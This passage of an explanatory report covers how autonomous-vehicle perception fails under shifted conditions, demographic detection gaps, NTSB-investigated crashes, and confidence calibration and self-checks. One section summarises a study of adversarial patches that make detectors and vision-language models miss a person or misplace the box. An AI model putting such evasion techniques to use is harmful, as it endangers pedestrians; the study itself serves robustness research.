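| Steer an indoor robot among moving people | Runs that reached the goal | 54% | 66% |
| Transfer a lidar detector from cars to a four-legged robot | Average precision for pedestrians, out of 100 | 41.5 | 52.9 |

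The baseline and the winner were both tested under the changed conditions, so their scores show what a determined team could achieve after a shift, but not how much the shift reduced accuracy.

In the first task, blur, blocked views and bad weather degraded the images. The winning model could evidently recognise that an image was damaged and still misread what it showed. It correctly answered every question about the corruption itself, compared with 82% for the baseline, but only 53% of multiple-choice questions about what was in the scene, compared with 79% for the baseline. Its lead came from the other kinds of question.

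The indoor robot used a colour camera that also measured depth, and was tested in simulated homes, offices and shops. It collided with a person in 39% of runs with the baseline system and 32% with the winning entry, both too high to be safe. On the four-legged robot, the sensor sits much lower than on a car and moves with the robot's gait, so people look different in its data than in data from a car. Teams had labelled examples from cars but none from the robot.

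Two of the tasks used lidar, so they don't measure how much accuracy a camera-based system would lose. Cameras can face a similar geometric problem, though. If staff move a ward camera from the ceiling to a wall, it shows the same patient from an unfamiliar angle, and none of these tasks tested that.

### Children and skin tone

A vision system may detect people less accurately if their group is rare in the training data or looks different to the camera, even when the road and weather are similar to those in the training data.

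The evidence is strongest for children. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled pedestrians in 8,311 street images and ran eight detectors on them. In the 2024 revision, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20 percentage points. The first version reported almost the same gap, and every detector missed children more often, by 13 to 28 points. It also reported that the detectors missed 68% of children and 42% of adults at night, though the night images contained only about 70 children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported that older software was clearly worse at detecting children.

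One cause is size. Li and colleagues found that both missed pedestrians and children tended to have small bounding boxes. A child 1.1 metres tall covers as many pixels in height at 16 metres as a 1.7-metre adult does at 25. If size alone explained the gap, a detector that first found the adult at 25 metres would not find the child until 16 metres, 0.6 seconds later at 50 km/h. Braking takes about 14 metres, which would leave only 2 metres, or 0.15 seconds, to react. Children were also only 3% of the labelled pedestrians. If they are as rare in training sets, that could add to the gap.

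The effect of skin tone is less clear, and the best-known figure is out of date. The first version of the study reported that detectors' miss rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* publicised that figure. Almost all of the difference came from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of about 30 points each; the other six averaged 0.2 points. In the 2024 revision, the overall gap was 0.44 points and not statistically significant.

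That doesn't establish that there is no gap. The sample included 789 dark-skinned people, so for a single detector the margin of error is about 4 points either way. Another test, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), sorted people by the Monk scale of skin tones and found higher recall for lighter skin. On a second measure, with equal samples from each group, it found no significant difference. (Skin tone has a more direct effect on camera-based pulse measurement.)

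Gender differences are small overall. In the first version of their study, Li and colleagues found a gap of 1.1 percentage points, which was not significant. At night, however, the detectors' miss rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for women than for men.

A much larger audit, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), examined posture by running eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors did worse on people who were seen from the side, had straight arms or had their legs together. Side views matter most because they usually show someone crossing the road. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about 9 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN and about 31 for ALFNet. Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, which suggests that fairness and accuracy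 need not conflict.

That audit did not sort people by age or skin tone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a recent study that revisited age, gender and skin tone in different weather and found stronger biases at night, but each of its datasets had fewer than 5,000 labelled pedestrians. The evidence for a skin-tone gap in pedestrian detection therefore still comes from fairly small samples, while several studies agree that there is a gap for children.

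Unequal treatment can also arise after a vehicle detects a pedestrian. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) examines whether language models that make driving decisions show the same racial and gender biases as human drivers when yielding to pedestrians.

### When the type of error changes

A shift in conditions can change the type of error as well as the number. At night, the YOLO models in the ACDC test failed mostly by missing people. They missed many more than by day, but 73–78% of the boxes they drew around people were correct, about the same as by day.

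Faster R-CNN also produced more false detections at night. Its precision for cars fell from 0.48 by day to 0.18 at night. Part of that drop comes from label shift, because the night images contain about 4 cars each and the daytime images about 11. But false car boxes per image also rose, from roughly 10 to 13.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) tested 11 models against adversarial patches, which are patterns a person could wear to avoid detection. Six of the models were detectors and five were vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and return a box around the requested object. The researchers digitally added the patches to photographs that each showed one person. They counted a failure only if the model had found the same person with a plain grey square covering part of the body, which ruled out failures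 caused by the covering alone.

The study then compared street images from Waymo's public dataset with photographs similar to those used to develop the patches. The table gives failures as a percentage of the images counted.

| Model | Images | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | Similar | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 57.7 |
| InternVL3-2B | Waymo | 4.6 | 1.3 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
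| GDINO-Tiny | Similar | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 63.6 |
| GDINO-Tiny | Waymo | 8.8 | 16.6 | 36.7 | 62.1 |
| YOLO11s | Similar | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 78.3 |
| YOLO11s | Waymo | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 86.1 |

InternVL3-2B is a vision-language model and GDINO-Tiny is a detector that accepts written descriptions. On the Waymo images, both mostly stopped missing the person and started putting the box in the wrong place. GDINO-Tiny's total failure rate hardly changed, so a single score would not have shown this shift. YOLO11s, a conventional detector, still failed mainly by missing the person. The test did not report models giving a person the wrong class.

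Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced bounding box more dangerous than no box, because a system can notice when the detector returns nothing. A missing box reveals an error in a test where every image contains one person, but not on a road, where an empty lane also produces no box. With a misplaced box, however, the car not only misses the real person but may also brake or swerve for one who isn't there, and a tracker may attach the false position to an existing track.

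The attacks assumed full access to each model, and nobody printed a patch and filmed it. InternVL3-2B was poor at finding people in the Waymo images even without a patch, so its Waymo figures come from only 305 images. The result shows that the type of error can change under a shift, but not how often this happens in traffic.

### How much training can recover

The simplest remedy for poor performance at night is to train on night images. BDD100K contains such images, but Mahin and colleagues left them out of training to measure how much accuracy is lost in conditions the model has not seen. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what happens when a developer overlooks a condition than of the best a camera can do in the dark.

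The available figures for remedies cover driving success and competition scores, so they don't measure how many of the people missed at night would be detected with a remedy.

| Remedy | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 recordings of the same conditions instead of 5 | Simulated driving, average over changed conditions | 52.4% | 57.2% | Mallak and Maalouf |
| Night recordings added to daytime ones | Simulated driving in a city by day | 60.6% | 70.1% | Mallak and Maalouf |
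| Features from a large pretrained model (CLIP) | Simulated driving, average over changed conditions | 57.2% | 86.4% | Mallak and Maalouf |
| Retraining and augmentation, combined | Questions on corrupted images | 43.5 | 61.0 | Kong and colleagues |
| Better adaptation to unlabelled data | Pedestrian detection on a four-legged robot | 41.5 | 52.9 | Kong and colleagues |

Adding more of the same kind of data helped least. The simulated car succeeded in every run under its training conditions. With five training recordings, its success rate was 47.6 points lower under other conditions, and adding nine more recordings closed a tenth of that gap. Mallak and Maalouf report a larger gain of 11.8 points, but that comparison also changes the training season from spring to summer.

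Training on more varied data improved results, though not in every condition. Adding rural night drives closed about a quarter of the gap for city driving by day but lowered performance in the original conditions by 1.7 points. Success in urban rain fell from 80.7% to 78.7%. After one change in conditions, a network trained in snow succeeded in 98% of runs, compared with 65% for one trained in summer. But the two networks faced different tests, because each one's changes were relative to its own training conditions. Their averages over all changed conditions were nearly equal, at 50.9% and 52.4%.

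The largest gains came from pretrained models, which have already learned general visual features from huge image collections. The driving network uses those features instead of learning its own from a few recordings. Features from CLIP closed about two thirds of the gap, and each decision took about 0.07 seconds. Features from BLIP-2, another pretrained model, closed slightly more and raised success to 88.5%, but each decision took 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Giving a network 16 successive frames instead of one lowered success from 57.2% to 49.2%.

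Augmentation alters training images, for example by adding blur, so that the model learns to cope with such differences. In adaptation, the model labels unlabelled data from the new setting, and engineers retrain it on the labels that seem reliable. The best RoboSense entries used both but usually combined them with larger models or other changes, so the results don't show how much each technique contributed. The baseline for the four-legged robot already used adaptation, so the 11-point gain came from doing it better.

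Pretrained models that detect people well in ordinary photographs can do much worse on road images. In Liang and colleagues' test, without any patch, the larger pretrained models found 28% to 91% of people in the Waymo images, although all of them had found at least 83% in ordinary photographs. The three small conventional detectors found 66% to 76% of people in the Waymo images.

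## How does a perception error lead to a crash?

A late or missed detection leads to a crash when it leaves a vehicle too little road to stop in. The distance a vehicle needs is

d = vt + v² ÷ 2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay between first detecting an obstacle and braking, and a is its deceleration. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a one-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car covers 30 metres before the brakes engage and 64 metres while they slow it, a total of 94 metres. If it first detects a stationary obstacle at a shorter distance D, it hits the obstacle at a speed of √(v² − 2a(D − vt)).

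| Distance at first detection | Road left when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 94 m | 64 m | 0 |
| 90 m | 60 m | 8 m/s (28 km/h) |
| 80 m | 50 m | 14 m/s (51 km/h) |
| 60 m | 30 m | 22 m/s (79 km/h) |
| 30 m | 0 m | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |

A braking car loses almost half of its speed in the last 14 metres before it stops, so if it detects an obstacle 14 metres too late, it hits the obstacle at 51 km/h. The car also crashes if it detects the obstacle at 94 metres but the software takes two seconds instead of one to start braking. In that case, the impact speed is about 74 km/h.

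Braking too late to avoid a crash can still greatly reduce the risk of serious injury. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates serious crashes, gives an example in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). If a car travelling at 119 km/h brakes hard about 45 metres from a stationary vehicle, it hits the vehicle at about 63 km/h. According to an analysis of crash data by Doecke and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, this lower speed reduces the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

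The NTSB names a probable cause and contributing factors for each crash it investigates, but does not assign fault or legal liability. In the crashes below, perception errors used up part of the time and distance available to avoid a collision, and planning rules, inattentive people and company decisions used up the rest.

### Tempe: a pedestrian with no history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, carried lidar, radar and cameras, and the system reported no sensor fault.

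The radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. At 20 metres per second, with a one-second delay, the car needed about 49 metres to stop. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
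|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

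The system predicted each object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. When an object's class changed, the system stopped using its past positions. It therefore treated the woman as stationary until it had a new history, then as travelling along the lane like a car or a bicycle. At a normal walking pace, she would have moved more than 5 metres across the road between 5.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact, but the system did not use its measurements of that movement.

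The system could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. In Piazzoni and colleagues' crossing scenario, the simulated car failed to brake for a similar reason. Its tracker kept starting new tracks.

A planning rule then used up most of the remaining time. When a situation required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sharp increase in braking, the system suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator was supposed to take over, although no alert sounded. Uber told the NTSB it had added the delay out of concern about false alarms.

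The suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. When it ended, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because its designers had not allowed it to brake at its maximum just to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the suppression could have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h, but the system's limit on how quickly braking could increase also prevented this.

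Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving, which left only the operator to intervene. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed the video that showed whether operators were watching the road.

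The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because of the phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also found that the classification errors were a known limitation that Uber had not managed adequately. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake fully even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash.

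### San Francisco: a misread collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her before stopping. It then drove forward about 6 metres with her underneath, reaching about 12 km/h.

Cruise told NHTSA in its November 2023 recall notice that the software had wrongly identified the impact as a side collision. The planner's rule for such collisions was to pull over out of traffic. That rule makes sense after a minor scrape, when a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. Cruise's remedy for the 950 recalled vehicles was new software that keeps the car stationary in such cases.

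The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera had recorded the woman's lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. After the impact, the perception system both misread the collision and lost the person. The car had already stopped and only had to stay still, so stopping distance played no part in its second movement.

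Nobody was in the Cruise car's driver's seat, so inattention inside the car played no part. The human driver who caused the first collision fled. Cruise's conduct mattered mainly after the crash. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that left out the dragging. The NTSB has not published a probable cause for this crash.

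### Ford BlueCruise: stationary cars at high speed

BlueCruise is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but they must keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using it drove into stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

The Philadelphia crash on 3 March left a partial sensor record. A driver had stopped in the left lane behind a disabled car, apparently to help. The Ford approached at about 115 km/h in a work zone with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. Two seconds and 64 metres before impact, its recorder logged a moving vehicle slightly farther ahead and to the right, probably a car that had just swerved around the obstruction.

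From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the recorder logged no vehicle ahead. A stationary vehicle first appeared in the data 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Even immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the speed only to about 103 km/h. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but nobody knows whether it sounded.

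A stored image from one second before impact clearly shows the stopped car about 30 metres ahead, yet the camera software reported no threat. The NTSB concludes that the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from radar. The recorder logged only the vehicle identified as being in front, so other detections may be missing from the data.

On 24 February in San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 120 km/h hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. The equivalent recorder saved no data from the crash, possibly because it lost power. Data from other modules show that emergency braking was on but was not triggered. They don't show whether the camera or radar detected the Honda.

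Three functions could have responded in either crash, and each had a different rule.

| Function | Rule for stationary vehicles |
|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | No response above 65 mph (105 km/h) |
| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes only at confidence 5 out of 5, from camera and radar combined |
| Forward collision warning | Needs less certainty than emergency braking |

Both cars were travelling faster than 105 km/h, so cruise control would not have slowed them even if the sensors had detected the stopped vehicles early. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to identify a stationary vehicle with enough confidence at night and at such speeds.

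Driver-assistance systems discount stationary objects because highways are full of them. Radar measures speed well, but a stopped car, a bridge and an overhead sign all approach at the moving car's speed, so speed cannot distinguish them. Position helps less at long range, because a sign 5 metres above the road appears only about 3 degrees higher than the road beneath it from 100 metres away. A vehicle that the sensors have detected moving is much easier to distinguish from a bridge, and Ford's cruise control continues to respond to such a vehicle after it stops.

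The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. In the San Antonio crash, it attributed that failure to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and to overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor, and said the Honda may have stopped because its driver was drunk.

In Philadelphia, the NTSB attributed the driver's failure to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. It listed the Ford's speed and Ford's decision not to tie BlueCruise to its speed-limit system as contributing factors. It did not name perception as a cause, even though this is the crash with direct evidence that the sensors detected the other car too late. At the speed limit, the Ford would have needed about 49 metres to stop instead of about 105, and the NTSB concluded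 that the Ford's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help.

### Driver overreliance

Overreliance means using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not built for. Ford tried to prevent it with a camera that tracks the driver's gaze and alerts them after five seconds of looking away. But a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look elsewhere 96% of the time without an alert. At 120 km/h, the car travels 167 metres during each five-second gap.

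The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road three times, for no more than about a second in total, but the monitoring system still rated the driver attentive. The Philadelphia driver faced forward for the last five seconds and was also rated attentive, but an image from the monitoring camera shows what appears to be a phone in the driver's hand, near the top of the steering wheel. These were also failures of machine vision, because the system used gaze direction to measure attention.

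In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), which the NTSB cites, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances away shorter than 1.1 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 17 metres in the extra half second. Rare hazards are also easier to miss. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) found that people who saw each road scene briefly missed 57% of the hazards when only 1% of scenes contained one.

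Improving a driver assistance system's perception can lead to more crashes if drivers become less attentive. Suppose a system misses 100 hazards over some distance and its drivers catch 99 of them, leaving one crash. If better software halves the misses to 50, but drivers who have seen fewer failures now catch only 96%, two crashes remain. These figures are invented, but there is evidence for the change in behaviour. The NTSB cites research in which drivers did more unrelated tasks with a carmaker's later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its earlier ones.

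It is harder to show that driver assistance increases crashes overall. Distracted and drunk drivers also crash without it, and the Philadelphia driver's estimated blood alcohol was roughly twice the legal limit. Cicchino (2024), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared vehicles from two manufacturers and found no lower crash rate for those with Level 2 systems than for similar ones with only crash-avoidance features. This is evidence against a safety benefit in vehicles from 2013 to 2019, but it does not show that Level 2 systems increase crashes.

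### Tesla: braking for nothing

A false detection can make a car brake on an empty road, which drivers call phantom braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into phantom braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the document that opened the inquiry, lists 354 complaints in nine months. By the time the agency closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, most of which Tesla had received directly.

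The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reports that in a typical event, the vehicle slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead that could explain the braking, and many reported sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which came from cruise control and related driver-assistance features, not the separate emergency braking system.

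NHTSA identified no collisions. Whether such braking leads to a rear-end crash depends on the gap between the cars. If a car loses 24 km/h over two seconds, a following car that keeps its speed gets about 7 metres closer in that time and another 7 metres closer every second afterwards. The following driver has about ten seconds before impact if the gap is 60 metres, but only about three if it is 15 metres.

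The cause remains uncertain. Some of Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which suggests a perception problem but does not prove one. Reports also rose with publicity, so they are a poor measure of how often the braking happened. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and incident reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

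NHTSA closed the inquiry without requiring any action from Tesla, citing the low demonstrated hazard. It did not name a probable cause, and it said that closing the inquiry did not rule out a safety defect.

### How designers balance misses against false braking

Ford's and Tesla's cruise control systems show opposite errors in the same function. Reducing one error usually increases the other, as with a detector's confidence threshold.

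Stopped vehicles in a car's lane, like falls on a quiet ward, are so rare that false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs, bridges and other fixed objects in an hour of highway driving and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once in 10,000 hours. If the system mistakes one fixed object in 100,000 for an obstacle, it brakes falsely once every 100 hours, or 100 times for each stopped vehicle. For false braking to be no more common than correct braking, the system could mistake only one object in 10 million.

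Designers can require more certainty for stronger responses, as Ford did for emergency braking compared with a warning. They can also require two sensors to agree. If a camera and a radar each detect 90% of stopped cars and their misses are independent, both sensors will detect only 81% of the cars, but false detections will fall much further because the two sensors seldom make the same mistake.

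The system can also wait for more evidence, but the car keeps moving while it waits. Uber's car travelled almost 19 of the last 22 metres before impact during the one-second suppression. Ford's speed cut-off avoids false braking at high speeds, where it would be most disruptive, but it also removes a layer of protection when a missed obstacle is most likely to kill.

Braking gently while the system checks the evidence is often a better compromise. In the opening example, a car that detects an obstacle at 80 metres and waits one second before braking hits it at 14 metres per second. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared during that second, and then at 7, it hits the obstacle at about 3 metres per second. If the detection is false, the car has lost only 11 km/h, less than in the typical Tesla complaint. This works only if the first weak detection comes early enough. It did in Tempe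 but, as far as the record shows, not in Philadelphia.

Customer feedback can also push designers towards accepting misses. Drivers immediately notice false braking and complain about it, but a system that ignores stopped cars at high speed seems to work perfectly on almost every trip. Accepting more misses may look reasonable when a human is supposed to catch them. Uber and Ford both relied on a human to do this, and in all three of their crashes the person was not paying attention.

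## Can a vision system notice that it is failing, and do other sensors help?

A vision system can notice some of its own failures. It can assign low confidence to a doubtful detection, flag an image unlike its training data, or detect that glare has washed out part of the picture. It is much worse at noticing that it has missed something, because a missed object leaves no output to check. Radar and lidar can reveal some of those misses, but only if the software combines the sensor data well.

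### Calibrated confidence

The simplest self-check is the confidence score, which is useful only if it matches how often the detector is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Engineers sort detections into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of detections that are correct, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |share correct − average confidence|

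Here n is the number of detections in a bin and N is the total. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes:

| Confidence | Boxes | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points.

This detector is overconfident in every bin. Engineers can correct that without retraining it. In temperature scaling, they divide each raw score s by a constant T before converting it to a confidence:

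confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s/T))

Raising T from 1 to 1.6 lowers the confidence for a raw score of 2.2 from 0.90 to 0.80, which matches the top bin. Engineers choose T using labelled images kept out of training. Another method, isotonic regression, fits a rising step-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. Neither method makes the detector find objects it missed.

Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error for the five detectors they trained on clear days and tested in bad weather. The table gives the error in percentage points.

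| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 |

The YOLO models had slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) at night than by day, although their mAP more than halved. This is possible because ECE covers only the boxes that a detector reports. If a detector reports ten cars at a confidence of 0.9 and nine are real, its calibration is perfect, even if it missed 50 others.

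A low ECE can also hide overconfidence in the boxes that matter. Suppose a detector outputs 900 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, of which 1% are correct, and 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.90, of which 60% are correct. The confident boxes are wrong four times as often as their confidence implies, but the ECE is only 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. The YOLO figures are therefore weak evidence that a planner could trust those models at night. The figures for Faster R-CNN and DETR show more clearly that those models' confidence was already unreliable in daylight and became less reliable in every other condition.

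### Does calibration survive corrupted inputs?

A calibrator fitted to one set of images can become wrong when conditions change. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Query2Uncertainty* on two 3D object detectors, one using six cameras and the other using lidar, with otherwise identical architectures. They fitted calibrators to ordinary nuScenes recordings and then corrupted the test data in ten ways, at three levels of severity. To keep near-zero confidence scores from dominating the results, they discarded boxes below a minimum score and averaged over minimums from 0.05 to 0.60.

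The table gives calibration error in percentage points. "Per class" means a separate calibrator for each type of object.

| Method | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Isotonic regression, per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Density-aware isotonic regression, per class | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

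Beemelmanns and colleagues write that ordinary calibration is little better than none when the input is corrupted. Their figures support this for scaling the camera detector's confidence with a single temperature, but that method barely helped on ordinary images either. Isotonic regression fitted to each class removed 5.6 points of calibration error from the camera detector both before and after corruption. It did not remove the error that corruption added, so the remaining error more than doubled.

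Density-aware calibration is meant to remove that added error by lowering confidence when an object looks unfamiliar. The detector represents each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers. The researchers recorded these lists for correct detections in the training data and fitted a model of how densely they cluster. When the detector is in use, a candidate whose list falls in a sparse region gets a higher temperature. In the example above, the temperature might rise from 1.6 to 2.4, which would lower the confidence from 0.80 to 0.71.

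Density-aware calibration reduced error by only about 0.2 points under corruption when each class had its own calibrator. It helped more when one isotonic calibrator served all classes of the lidar detector, reducing error from 15.7 to 10.0 points. It also helped more when the city changed. For a camera detector trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, error was 10.1 points without calibration, 5.1 with isotonic regression and 3.6 with the density-aware version. In most of these tests, however, choosing a good ordinary calibrator mattered more than adding density.

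Confidence was a poorer guide to where an object was than to whether it was there. A stricter version of the measure counts a box as fully correct only if its centre is in the right place, and as half correct if the centre is one metre off. By that measure, the camera detector's error under corruption was 29.1 points without calibration and 22.2 with the best calibration method. A detector could correctly report with high confidence that a pedestrian is present and still misjudge whether the pedestrian is in the car's lane.

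### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The density model can also serve as an alarm. Engineers run the training images through a network, record its internal features and set a density threshold that nearly all of those images pass. The system then flags any new image or object whose features have a density below the threshold. When Beemelmanns and colleagues brightened camera images in steps, the densities moved steadily away from their usual range, so the alarm may respond to glare.

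The check has a different purpose from a check on the operational design domain. A car's position can show that it has left its mapped area, but not what its model failed to learn inside that area. Hodge and colleagues distinguish gaps caused by too little data from those caused by training itself. For example, engineers may choose the training settings with the best overall score and end up with a model that cannot recognise one particular traffic sign. They also list hardware faults that make inputs unfamiliar on an ordinary road, such as a blurred camera or a worn mounting that lets a sensor vibrate.

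A more sensitive alarm catches more unfamiliar frames but also wrongly flags more ordinary ones. At ten frames a second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour, so an alarm that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames would go off about 360 times an hour. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring ten unfamiliar frames in a row, but a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in that time.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. A bus painted in an unusual pattern may be easy to detect, while a pedestrian in dark clothing at night may be hard to detect even if the training data included similar pedestrians. If the system computes density only for candidate objects, it cannot use density to flag an object that never becomes a candidate. A check on the whole image avoids this problem but may miss small objects.

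### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range and guarantees how often the range contains the truth. Suppose engineers have 99 recordings of cars whose distance they know. They run the detector on each recording, note the error in its distance estimate and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, they take the error at position

(99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90

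If the 90th error is 1.8 metres, the system reports every later estimate with a margin of plus or minus 1.8 metres. For example, it reports a car estimated at 30 metres as between 28.2 and 31.8 metres away.

The guarantee does not depend on how the detector works. If the new recording comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest error.

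That argument fails under distribution shift. Distance errors tend to be larger in fog, so a new error is more likely to rank among the largest. The system still reports plus or minus 1.8 metres, but the true distance falls outside that range more than 10% of the time.

Even without a shift, the guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 80% of driving is by day with 97.5% coverage and 20% is at night with 60% coverage, the average is

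0.80 × 97.5% + 0.20 × 60% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but someone who drives only at night gets 60%. Engineers can fit a separate range for night if they have enough night recordings and can tell whether it is night. They should also count encounters rather than frames, because 99 successive frames of one car contain little more information than a single frame.

A range around a detected car gives no information about cars the system missed. Engineers can use the same method to limit misses by setting the confidence threshold at the tenth-lowest score among 99 real pedestrians. A new pedestrian from the same conditions then has at most a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold. But if the detector drew no box for ten or more of the 99, the tenth-lowest score is zero, and no usable threshold can meet the 10% limit.

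### Checking for a blocked or dazzled camera

Some checks examine the image without identifying what is in it. Software can count the pixels at maximum brightness, a number that rises in direct sun, and measure the sharpness of edges, which falls in fog or when the lens is out of focus. A patch that stays the same while the car moves is probably dirt on the lens. Where the views of two cameras overlap, both should show the same objects.

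These checks take little computation, but they work best for large faults. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a car 100 metres ahead covers about 33 by 28 pixels, less than 0.05% of the image. A small patch of glare can therefore hide the car while the rest of the image looks normal. A check that concentrates on the road ahead does better, but it may not distinguish fog from an empty concrete road, because both can appear as a smooth grey patch.

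That ambiguity is one reason a self-check can fail along with the detector it checks. Both use the same camera, and sometimes the same network and training data. If fog hides the edges of a stopped truck, the detector misses the truck and the check may not flag the error.

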